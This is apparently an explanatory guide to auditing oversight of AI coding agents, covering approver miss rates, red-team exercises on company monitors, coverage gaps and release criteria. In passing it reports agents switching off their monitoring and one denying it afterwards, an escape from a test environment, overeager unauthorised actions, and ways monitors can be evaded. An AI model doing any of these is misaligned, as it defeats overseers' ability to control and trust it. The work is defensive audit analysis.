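An approver's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. The miss rate was 17% on 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.

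The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the set omits any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the approver treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. At the shop, an approver might treat "fix the timeouts" as permission to restart the payment service in the middle of a sale.

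### The permission-gate study

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this problem of consent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others only implied that some old items needed attention. They also varied in how many items they seemed to cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

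Each request had a fixed list of the items it authorised, derived mechanically from its ticket number, owner and environment. An action was unauthorised if it changed anything not on the list. A language model judged each action against the list. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode let 115 of the unauthorised changes through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8 to 87.4). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, or 19.8%.

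Part of the problem was that the approver never saw 93 of the changes. The agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. Skipping review is reasonable for ordinary code, which people can safely check later, but not for a file that controls a live system, such as the shop's payment configuration. Edits to those files should go to the approver too.

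The approver also did badly on the 160 changes it judged, letting through 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). It was more likely to stop a sweeping deletion than a small deletion of someone else's work, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Ji and colleagues suspect it treats the size of an action as a sign of danger instead of checking whether the user has authority over the target. It could rarely check, because the information about who owns what is usually in the tool results that the software withholds from it.

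Ji and colleagues don't think their figures contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's false-alarm rate comes from ordinary work, most of which is plainly harmless, whereas the study placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names. The study's 81.0% miss rate also counts edits that the approver never saw. The study used one model, simulated tools and one run per request, and it describes the product as of April 2026. The shop's own miss rate would depend a good deal on how clearly its engineers write their requests, so neither 17% nor 81% is a reliable estimate of it.

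### Later measurements

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the controlled test, in which paid testers had blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), and unlike the testers', its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers had blocked only six. Adding a second check by a person who approves commands out of habit would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

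After Anthropic strengthened the approver, its miss rate on synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with hostile text, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approver, so the result is mostly due to the models. The effect of an approver was clearer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where an automated reviewer was associated with a fall in the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

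Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests. The tests also used clearly dangerous commands or deliberate attacks, so they don't establish how well the approver now handles the ambiguous requests in Ji and colleagues' study.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose the shop's agents attempt 10,000 actions in a month, and ten of them exceed the engineer's authority. For *N* actions, a harmful share *b*, a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the expected numbers are:

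- harmful actions that pass: *N* × *b* × *m* = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- harmless actions blocked: *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The approver blocks about 48 actions, of which about eight are harmful. Roughly five in six blocks are mistakes, even though the false-alarm rate is under half a percent, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. An engineer who sees this every week may start overriding blocks by habit, much as she used to approve requests.

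The table changes only the miss rate and keeps false alarms at 0.4%. The last column assumes that misses are independent of each other.

| Miss rate | Harmful actions that pass | Share of blocks that are correct | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (synthetic attacks, after strengthening) | 0.7 | 19% | 52% |
| 11% (commands in the tester study) | 1.1 | 18% | 69% |
| 17% (real overeager actions) | 1.7 | 17% | 84% |
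| 70.3% (ambiguous requests, judged actions only) | 7.0 | 7% | over 99% |
| 81.0% (ambiguous requests, all actions) | 8.1 | 5% | over 99% |

Even with a 7% miss rate, the shop is more likely than not to let something harmful through each month. Getting that chance below 10% would take a miss rate of about 1%, far below any measured in these tests. If a single bad action could close the business, the shop needs a control that doesn't depend on the approver, such as an agent account without permission to take that action.

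The same calculation shows why the approver has two stages. The first stage alone would let through 0.7 harmful actions instead of 1.7, but it would block about 850 harmless ones instead of 40. At the 19.8% false-alarm rate in Ji and colleagues' study, the approver would block almost 2,000 harmless actions a month, and the staff would probably switch it off.

### Checking before the action or afterwards

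A monitor that reviews an agent's work afterwards doesn't delay that work, and a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time. It can also assess a whole session at once. OpenAI uses one on its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level.

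That comes to about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed. Outside evaluators also later found that some traffic never reached the monitor.

Reviewing actions after they happen means catching mistakes late. OpenAI's monitor works this way, though the company hopes a faster version could eventually check actions first. Carlucci and colleagues cited a wait of around 30 minutes for human review. With that delay, a bad payment setting would mean about half an hour of lost sales. If a customer list has gone to a stranger, later review can only help the shop limit the damage.

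*Shall We Approve?* compared checking an agent's commands beforehand with undoing them afterwards, on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had requested also destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with an approver that saw each command's effects before they became permanent, and in 35.3% with a system that showed the agent its changes afterwards and let it undo them. On 682 other tasks, the undo system did slightly worse than no safeguard (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it. The systems differed in more than timing, since the agent itself did the later check instead of an independent monitor. Checking first took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, which is a short wait for anything irreversible. The shop could reasonably leave automatically reversible changes to the monitor.

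### What an auditor should ask

The auditor starts by asking who can write each of the approver's inputs. Auto mode treats the user's messages as authoritative. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, put its instruction in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call the study presented. That fits auto mode's design, but it means the approver offers little protection if someone else uses the engineer's session. Guarding against that requires fresh authentication.

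Missing inputs matter as much, because a command may run a script whose contents the approver never sees. *Shall We Approve?* paired each of its dangerous tasks with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver without information about the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, while one with that information blocked 1.0%. The same paper also tested Claude Code, where harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with the built-in approver and 6.9% with one that had information about effects. Both set-ups used other companies' models, so these aren't the error rates of Anthropic's product, but the results suggest that making an approver stricter is a poor substitute for showing it what a command does.

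An approver should also be independent of the agent. If both run on the same model, they may misread a request in the same way. Auto mode sends review requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but according to Anthropic, the software may fall back on the agent's model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. The auditor should check the logs to see which model reviewed each request. Anthropic's approver also reads the same project instruction file as the agent, so a bad line there can mislead both. The auditor should find out whether the agent can edit that file. Anthropic closed a similar gap by having the software ignore approver settings stored inside a project, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions.

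To test what happens when the approver fails, the auditors disconnect it from its model, or return an answer it can't read, and see whether the action runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code fails closed, meaning it denies an action when it gets no verdict. But these denials don't appear in the list of recent denials that users can review, so the auditors should also check whether anyone at the shop notices that the approver has stopped working.

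The last question is who can change the approver's rules. In Anthropic's design, a developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules. To set a limit that doesn't depend on the approver's judgement, an administrator has to use a deny rule in the centrally managed settings, which takes effect before the approver sees the request. A customer who writes a new list of rules discards the built-in ones unless the new list includes them.

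The vendor can change the rules too. Anthropic's engineering account gave pushing code straight to a project's main branch as an example of what auto mode blocks, but according to the current manual, auto mode allows it by default. A shop that relied on the old rule would have lost that protection without changing any settings. Auditors should record the version and rules they tested, and the shop should repeat the tests after each update.

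### Habitual clicking and hidden errors

An automated approver looks like an improvement on a person who approves nearly everything. At the testers' catch rate, 8.6 of the shop's ten harmful actions would pass each month, compared with 1.7 at Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker than the controlled test because a model graded the harm and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

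Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

An approver can also hide errors from the people responsible for them. A prompt at least gives the engineer a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job. In auto mode, the software reports a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the engineer may see only a finished task. A harmful action that the approver wrongly allows is even harder to spot, because it looks just like the thousands it was right to allow. A blind spot in a widely used approver also affects every customer at once, while a careless engineer affects only one team.

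The shop can send the engineer a daily summary of blocked actions, but harmful actions that the approver allowed are harder to find. With 1.7 harmful actions among roughly 10,000, someone who reads 50 allowed actions chosen at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing one. Planting 50 fake harmful requests, as auditors do to test an operator's attention, would be more useful. At a 17% miss rate, the approver should allow eight or nine of them, and a much higher number would suggest that it had got worse.

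## How outside audits have been set up and what they found

The shop can plant fake requests only for the kinds of harm its own staff have thought of. Outside auditors may think of others, but they need the company's permission and a lot of its help. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders test the software that oversees their agents. METR sent a researcher to each company, Redwood Research sent one to OpenAI, and Apollo Research tested auto mode, Anthropic's automated approver. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and its *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* gives early lessons from testing the monitors that AI companies run over their own agents.

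### Three exercises compared

According to METR, David Rein spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise at OpenAI that mainly examined how much of the agents' work the monitoring covered and whether agents could disable or subvert it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) briefly describes a pilot that Apollo ran partly to work out how to test monitors.

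| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research on auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems and information, with staff on hand to answer questions | Code, documents, the monitor's instructions and settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff | Real coding sessions, to which the testers added harmful actions |
| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August | Not published |
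| Staffing | One researcher | Two researchers, one from each organisation | Not published |
| Confidentiality | Full report to Anthropic, redacted version to some METR staff | Full report to OpenAI, redacted version to the leaders of METR and Redwood Research | Short public summary |
| Output | 26-page report, recordings of covert attacks, a small test set | 61-page report, brief public post | Recommendations for each weakness |
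| Follow-up | Anthropic fixed some weaknesses; METR published more findings in May | OpenAI says it fixed those affecting production safeguards | Anthropic carried out the recommendations |

Rein found that Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on information that an agent could change, and partly on agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. Anthropic fixed one fault within a day. METR concluded that nothing Rein found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Rein suspected that between 5 and 20 basic faults remained.

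He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. Both judgements can be true, because a monitor with a 20% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, would catch at least one of ten attacks about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). On average, though, eight of the ten would get through, and one of those could cause the damage.

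Much of Rein's confidence came from the agents' ignorance. He gave models 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59%, or about 19 out of 32, which random guessing would match or beat nearly one time in five. A researcher who works on monitoring scored about 90%, though on only 12 of the ideas. Rein called this reliance on ignorance "security by obscurity" and expected that agents trained on all the relevant code could get away with serious attacks if they were misaligned.

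The assumption that an agent doesn't know how its monitor works held fairly well at Anthropic in early March 2026, but there is little reason to expect it to last, because models are improving and OpenAI's internal coding agents can already inspect their own safeguards. An auditor should record this assumption with a date and retest it on each new model.

At OpenAI, the auditors found that the monitoring system relied too much on agents not interfering with what reached the monitor. But they also found that, with minor exceptions, the monitor received the same full record the agent saw, according to Cross (2026) in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*. Its instructions told it to look for sabotage, deception, data theft and scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the company doesn't share.

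Apollo Research used three kinds of test on auto mode. In the first, testers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. The second used existing sets of test cases, such as MonitoringBench. The third was "dynamic off-policy" testing. Off-policy generally means that the agent doesn't choose the harmful actions itself, so testers can examine the approver without waiting for an agent to misbehave. The only finding in the public account is that the tests identified areas for improvement across a range of failures. Anthropic, the client, produced its own figures for auto mode on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, probably as part of the same collaboration.

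For other auditors, the pilot's more useful result is a list of design questions that Apollo Research thinks every maker of such software has to answer. One is when to step in. If the payment agent writes a script that would empty the order queue, the approver could block it when it is written or when it is run. Blocking early stops a lot of harmless drafts, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm. Another is what counts as authorisation from a user who has started a job that will run for days. Makers also have to decide which destinations are safe for which data, and how to give the approver enough context to judge an action without giving it so much that hostile text can mislead it. Ji and colleagues' study suggests that auto mode had trouble with at least authorisation and context.

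### What the 75% to 94% estimate counted

The most widely quoted result of the OpenAI exercise is that roughly 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) has the definitions needed to interpret it. The auditors counted traffic that met all of these conditions:

- it came from inside OpenAI
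- it came from agents, as opposed to staff asking a model single questions
- it used models at least as strong as GPT-5.5
- it passed through the Responses API, an interface through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models

The estimate left out agents that used a separate service for OpenAI's researchers, because METR couldn't determine how much traffic that service carried. At the start of the exercise, the monitoring also didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of those runs between March and June. METR warned of "substantial uncertainty in both directions" even for the traffic the estimate covered.

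For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the eligible share was much higher, at 99.2%. Codex traffic was part of the total, so the share for the remaining traffic must have been lower than the headline range. If Codex accounted for half of the traffic, only about 51% to 89% of the other half would have been eligible. An auditor would want to know which agents made up the rest and what they could do, because a small unmonitored group with powerful permissions may matter more than a large one that only reads files.

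"Eligible" traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor. Some of it might not arrive because of an error, a bug or *load shedding*, where an overloaded system drops part of its work. According to OpenAI's figures, the monitor's error rate was below 0.2% of requests. The system also didn't monitor one kind of routine event, which METR estimated left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. OpenAI's staff had spotted this problem before the audit began and fixed it during the audit.

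For a rough idea of how the losses add up, take 10,000 Codex requests from that period and assume that each counts equally:

| Step | Requests remaining |
|---|---|
| All Codex requests | 10,000 |
| Eligible for monitoring (99.2%) | 9,920 |
| Left after the unmonitored events (about 10% lost) | about 8,930 |
| Left after errors (up to 0.2% lost) | about 8,910 |

So a system with 99.2% of its traffic eligible may have monitored only about 89% of all its traffic. The true figure could be quite different, because the 10% is an uncertain estimate. OpenAI hadn't logged the data METR needed to work it out properly.

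GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that human reviewers examine only the activity the monitor flags, so people read a tiny part of what the monitor reads. According to OpenAI's own figures from March, fewer than one coding session in 10,000 led to a moderate-severity alert. IT Brief UK reports that these alerts went to two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. Such a system is supposed to work this way, but it means that "monitored" activity has usually been judged only by a language model.

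Bot Mutiny compares METR's 10% with OpenAI's statement in March that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. The two figures may not conflict, because they cover different months and OpenAI may have counted only traffic it intended to monitor. But someone who had read only the March figure would have expected almost complete monitoring. An auditor at the shop should ask separately how many of the agent's actions should reach the monitor, how many did, and how many a person looked at.

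### What the auditors recommended

METR thinks monitoring inside AI companies should be able to "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" by the agents it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*. Cross and the Italian technology site Punto Informatico list the auditors' main recommendations:

1. Make monitoring hard to avoid, and require explicit approval for any request that will go unmonitored.
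2. Check agents at regular intervals, such as every few minutes or messages, without waiting for them to finish.
3. Keep a careful account of every use of a model and compare it with the monitor's own log.
4. Test the monitoring system periodically for new weaknesses.
5. Separate the monitor more strictly from the agents.

The first makes the software monitor every agent unless someone has approved an exception. Commonly, engineers have to register each new agent with the monitor, so the ones they forget go unmonitored. Monitoring by default avoids this, and the list of exceptions shows the auditor where the gaps are.

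Regular checks don't depend on an agent soon finishing and handing control back to its user. They cost more because the monitor runs more often, and the monitor has to judge unfinished work, which again raises Apollo Research's timing question. For the payment agent, the interval between checks should be shorter than the time a bad change takes to do serious harm.

The third recommendation is similar to comparing changes with approvals at the shop's gate. The auditor needs a second count to compare with the monitor's log, such as one from the service that runs the model and charges for each use. If that service recorded 5,000 requests from the payment agent last week and the monitor's log shows 4,600, someone has to account for the other 400.

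Even a very accurate monitor does not protect against an agent that has permission to turn it off. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI has confirmed that agents based on its models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recently switched off the monitoring meant to detect unexpected behaviour. Constantin adds that, in one case, the agent then denied having done so.

### Reviewing a safety argument

METR also reviews companies' written arguments that their models are safe enough to use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's case that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including planting hidden flaws in code and corrupting the training data of later models. Its case also relied on the general claims that Opus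 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

For each claim, the reviewers considered whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether they agreed. They saw the full report, a critical review by a team inside Anthropic, and sample data from earlier tests, and they interviewed key employees. They also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions their judgement would depend on. Their follow-up questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report.

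METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Hiding a simple thought is easier than hiding a complicated plan, so Anthropic might have been too confident in its monitoring. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, some of them new and three of them significant. Anthropic had therefore used the review to improve its report before publishing it.

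A review like this can show that an argument depends on a monitor whose accuracy nobody has measured. Because the reviewers judge the evidence they receive and don't attack the system, they can't discover that the monitor misses a tenth of the traffic. A hostile audit can reveal that gap, but not how much risk it creates. METR has started to combine the two methods. Many of the systems that Rein attacked appear in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, and METR published his findings as part of a wider assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

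### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

Security firms were testing software for paying customers long before AI agents existed, and some now apply the same methods to agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), by a team at IBM Research, describes tests of two products in 2025. One was an assistant that finds and fixes faults in code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other was a service on which customers could build and publish their own agents.

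The testers first defined the attackers they would consider. For the assistant, these were an outsider who could only read code and report problems, and a project owner who could also change the code. For the building service, the attacker was an ordinary customer. The testers excluded customers who deliberately build a malicious agent, because that wouldn't reveal a flaw in the platform. They also received the assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They noted that this access mainly saved time, because a determined attacker could have worked out much the same information from outside.

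In both products, someone with ordinary access could make the machine behind the agent run unauthorized programs, and that machine had access to sensitive material it didn't need. As in the Comet audit, the agent was a confused deputy. US government testers looked for weaknesses of this kind in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

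The most instructive part for a hostile auditor came afterwards, when Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The answers were trust assumptions:

| What the developers assumed | Why it failed | What the fix has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user who asks the assistant to look at a problem consents to whatever it then does | The user may not see everything that the agent reads, and can't foresee its actions | Limit the agent's permissions to the task |
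| A list of permitted commands keeps the agent within bounds | Permitted commands can do more than the developers expected | Isolate whatever the agent runs, and treat it as untrusted |
| Cloud systems that were safe for ordinary applications are safe for agents | Their monitoring didn't flag harmful actions that came from a trusted internal service | Log and monitor the agent's own activity |
| Customers will add their own safeguards before putting an agent into use | The platform ran customers' code on its own machines from the start | Build isolation into the platform |

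These tests and the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in who the attacker is. In the IBM team's tests, a person used the agent as a tool, whereas METR and Redwood Research asked what the agent could do if it were the attacker. The shop has reason to test for both, but if it can afford only one test this year, the penetration test probably comes first, because strangers can already send complaints to the payment agent and the shop has seen no sign yet that the agent has aims of its own.

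### Running a test without causing the harm

An auditor who wants to show that a flaw could cause harm needs a way to do so without causing that harm. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations reached real organisations. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems. Four precautions make such incidents much less likely.

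The first is an isolated copy. The IBM team tested the GitHub assistant on a separate installation to avoid disrupting the live service. For the shop, the copy needs the same rules, gate and monitor as the original, with invented customers and a program that imitates the bank. It should connect to the internet or the shop's live network only where the test requires it and the auditors have listed the connection. Before starting the agent, the auditors should try to reach the live payment service from the copy to check that it is isolated, rather than rely on the diagram.

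The auditors at OpenAI couldn't have estimated coverage from a copy, however, because they needed to know what real agents had done over several months. The shop can give its auditors read-only access to old records for that purpose and keep the attacks on the copy.

Before the test, the shop and the auditors should also agree on a written scope. It names the systems the auditors may attack, the accounts they may use, the dates, the methods they must avoid and the person who gave permission. The shop can consent only for itself, so the systems of its bank and web host are out of bounds unless those companies also sign. When an AI agent takes part, the software around it has to enforce the scope too.

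Test credentials are accounts and keys that the shop creates for the exercise. They work only on the copy and expire on the last day. If an agent gets out, it has no credentials that the live service will accept. Separate accounts also make it easy to tell test activity from a real attack in the same week.

The fourth precaution is a stop rule, which sets out what ends the test. It should be written in advance because an auditor close to an interesting result will be tempted to let the agent run a little longer. The shop might stop if any traffic leaves the copy, if real customer data appears, if the live service changes unexpectedly, or if the auditors lose their own record of what the agent is doing. Anyone watching should be able to stop the test alone, for the same reasons as with the payment agent. After a stop, the auditors should check for anything still running, cancel the credentials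 and tell any outsiders the test may have affected.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

After an audit, the client wants to know how many flaws the auditors missed. *Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of the lake's fish.

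With flaws, two auditors take the place of the two catches. Suppose they examine the shop's software separately, and the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10 flaws, or 60%. If that is also the share of all flaws that the first auditor found, then 12 is 60% of the total, and the total is 20. In general, for auditors who find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws with *m* in common:

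*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

With such small numbers, one more or one fewer shared flaw changes the estimate a lot. If the auditors had shared 5 flaws, the estimate would be 24, with 7 unseen. If they had shared 7, it would be about 17, with 2 unseen. The auditors therefore need to agree on what counts as the same flaw. Kwon's experiments with reviews by language models showed that much can depend on whether partial matches count.

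A more serious problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Both auditors will notice a gate that approves requests after a timeout, but both may miss a fault that appears only when two engineers withdraw an approval in the same second. The easy flaws increase the overlap between the two lists, which looks like evidence that few flaws remain.

An invented case shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose the software has 40 flaws. Five are so obvious that both auditors always find them. Of the 35 hard ones, the first auditor finds 7 and the second finds 5. If they find hard flaws independently, they should have about one in common (35 × 1/5 × 1/7). The first auditor's total is again 12, the second's is 10, and they share 6. The formula again estimates 20 flaws with 4 unseen, but there are 40, with 24 unseen.

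The overlap will be larger still if the auditors have similar training or use the same checklist. Two reviews by the same language model could agree almost completely and miss all the same flaws. If the auditors instead divide the work, with one examining the gate and the other the monitor, they will find few of the same flaws however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high rather than too low.

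The shop can reduce these errors by choosing auditors with different backgrounds, having both examine the whole system, and keeping their lists apart until the end. It can also make separate estimates for easy and hard flaws, if it has enough of each. Even then, the estimate is best read as a minimum. An estimate of at least four more flaws is useful before a release because it gives the shop a reason to keep looking and to keep controls that would limit the damage from an unknown flaw.

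The two auditors in the OpenAI exercise produced a joint report, and nobody has published the separate counts required for this calculation. Rein estimated from experience that 5 to 20 faults remained at Anthropic. He also worked on both exercises, so both may have missed the kinds of faults he tends to overlook. Anderson made the same complaint about tiger teams.

### Payment, redaction and checks on fixes

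Outside auditors may still depend on the company they audit, most plainly for money. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, and Anthropic paid for Trajectory Labs' tests of auto mode. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to be gentle, or at least to make the client look responsible in public. Apollo Research used its account of the auto mode pilot to invite other makers of monitors to get in touch, and it sells its own oversight product, Watcher. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to want the figures as well as the summary.

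Even an unpaid auditor needs the company's permission to return, and the company can withdraw that access at any time. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to their rivals, which explains why OpenAI had the two researchers escorted on its premises and made them use its own devices. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Regulators may come to rely less on such promises. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported in October that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on subjects including security, monitoring and external evaluation.

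At the shop, the team that runs the payment service shouldn't choose the auditor or set the scope. The owner or the board can do both, and can promise the full fee whatever the auditor finds.

Control over the published account varies widely. In the OpenAI exercise, OpenAI could remove anything it decided, "in its sole discretion", was confidential or sensitive. METR had no right of its own to describe what OpenAI removed, and even the leaders of METR and Redwood Research received a redacted version of 38 pages. METR endorses every finding in the public post, so readers have good reason to believe what is there, but they can't tell whether something important is missing.

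Redactions can be justified because a full description of a weakness would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. METR accepted this reason, along with commercial secrecy, when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report. METR saw the report both with and without the redactions, so it could say publicly that they were small and marked where they occurred, and which of them mattered to its conclusions. It said similarly of the four companies in its 2026 risk report that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing they had redacted was important to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve that report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the campaign group Secure AI Now.

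A statement of this kind places little burden on the company. It reveals no secrets, and it lets readers tell a report with harmless gaps from one whose main finding is missing. The shop should write the right to make such a statement into the auditor's contract before the work starts, because a company that has just received bad news is unlikely to negotiate fairly.

The weakest point in all three exercises is the lack of any reported retest. METR and Redwood Research haven't checked OpenAI's fixes. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic carried out its recommendations, and METR reports that Anthropic fixed some of the problems Rein found, but neither has published a retest. Eykholt and colleagues promptly gave the developers technical details but report no second test of the same products.

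OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during the audit, so the auditors' coverage estimate describes a system that has since changed. A retest would have to measure coverage again as well as test the old weaknesses. Auditors would need new access to do this, so it makes sense to arrange the second visit when the company agrees to the first.

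## From findings to fixes and the release decision

The online shop plans to release a new version of its oversight software in three weeks, and its register still lists three findings. An engineer can approve her own request, the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of a longer change, and the gate lets a request through if nobody answers it. The shop has to decide which findings stop the release, how to fix them, and who is accountable for the remaining risk.

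### Confirming a finding and naming its owner

A developer who took no part in the audit first repeats each test on a fresh copy of the system, using the live system's settings, and records the exact version. The settings matter most for the timeout. If the auditors' copy let unanswered requests through only because it still had the default setting, the live gate may not have the fault.

Software makers that take reports from strangers are strict about this step. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat message. Its *Security Policy* asks reporters for a test that works on a current version, the location of the fault and the harm they demonstrated. The project gives low priority to reports without this evidence because it receives so many from AI-driven scanners. Anthropic, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws under a bug bounty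 policy, may close theoretical reports that a scanner or an AI model wrote.

Each finding then needs one owner with the power to change the faulty part. The misleading summary is hard to assign because one team at the shop designs the approval screen and another runs the gate, and each could reasonably wait for the other to act. The shop gives the finding to the head of the gate team and tells the screen designers that she can set their deadline.

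### Setting the bug bar before the results arrive

A security bug bar is a rule, set in advance, that determines which findings stop a release. Without one, a software team would choose its standard while facing a deadline and a finding that threatens that deadline. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues* recommends that teams rank threats against a bar their own organisation has created.

Microsoft also publishes severity criteria for AI systems. For hostile text that misleads a model, the rating depends on what an attacker gains. The rating is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. It drops to Important if the user has to click at least once. Harmful content, such as hate speech, gets no severity rating; Microsoft decides only whether to investigate it. The criteria are guidelines, and Microsoft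 also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

The distinction between attacks that need no click and attacks that need one makes sense when an attacker has to lure a stranger to a web page, but less sense at an approval gate, where clicking is the engineer's job. In Anthropic's controlled test, requiring a click stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. Microsoft's criteria for hostile text also don't cover an engineer who approves her own request, because that doesn't require anyone to mislead a model.

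The shop therefore writes its own bar:

| Level | Which findings belong here | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks release | A change can reach the payment service without a valid approval, or the approver can't see what the change is | No release until the fix passes a retest |
| Fix within 30 days | Harm follows only if a second control also fails | The shop may release with a temporary limit, and a named person accepts the risk |
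| Record | The finding can't affect payments, customer data or the ability to stop the agent | The auditors look at it again next time |

All three findings block the release. The shop's policy requires two people for payment changes, so an engineer's approval of her own request isn't valid. The release bar doesn't depend on the engineers' honesty, though someone will probably cite it as a reason to let the self-approval finding wait.

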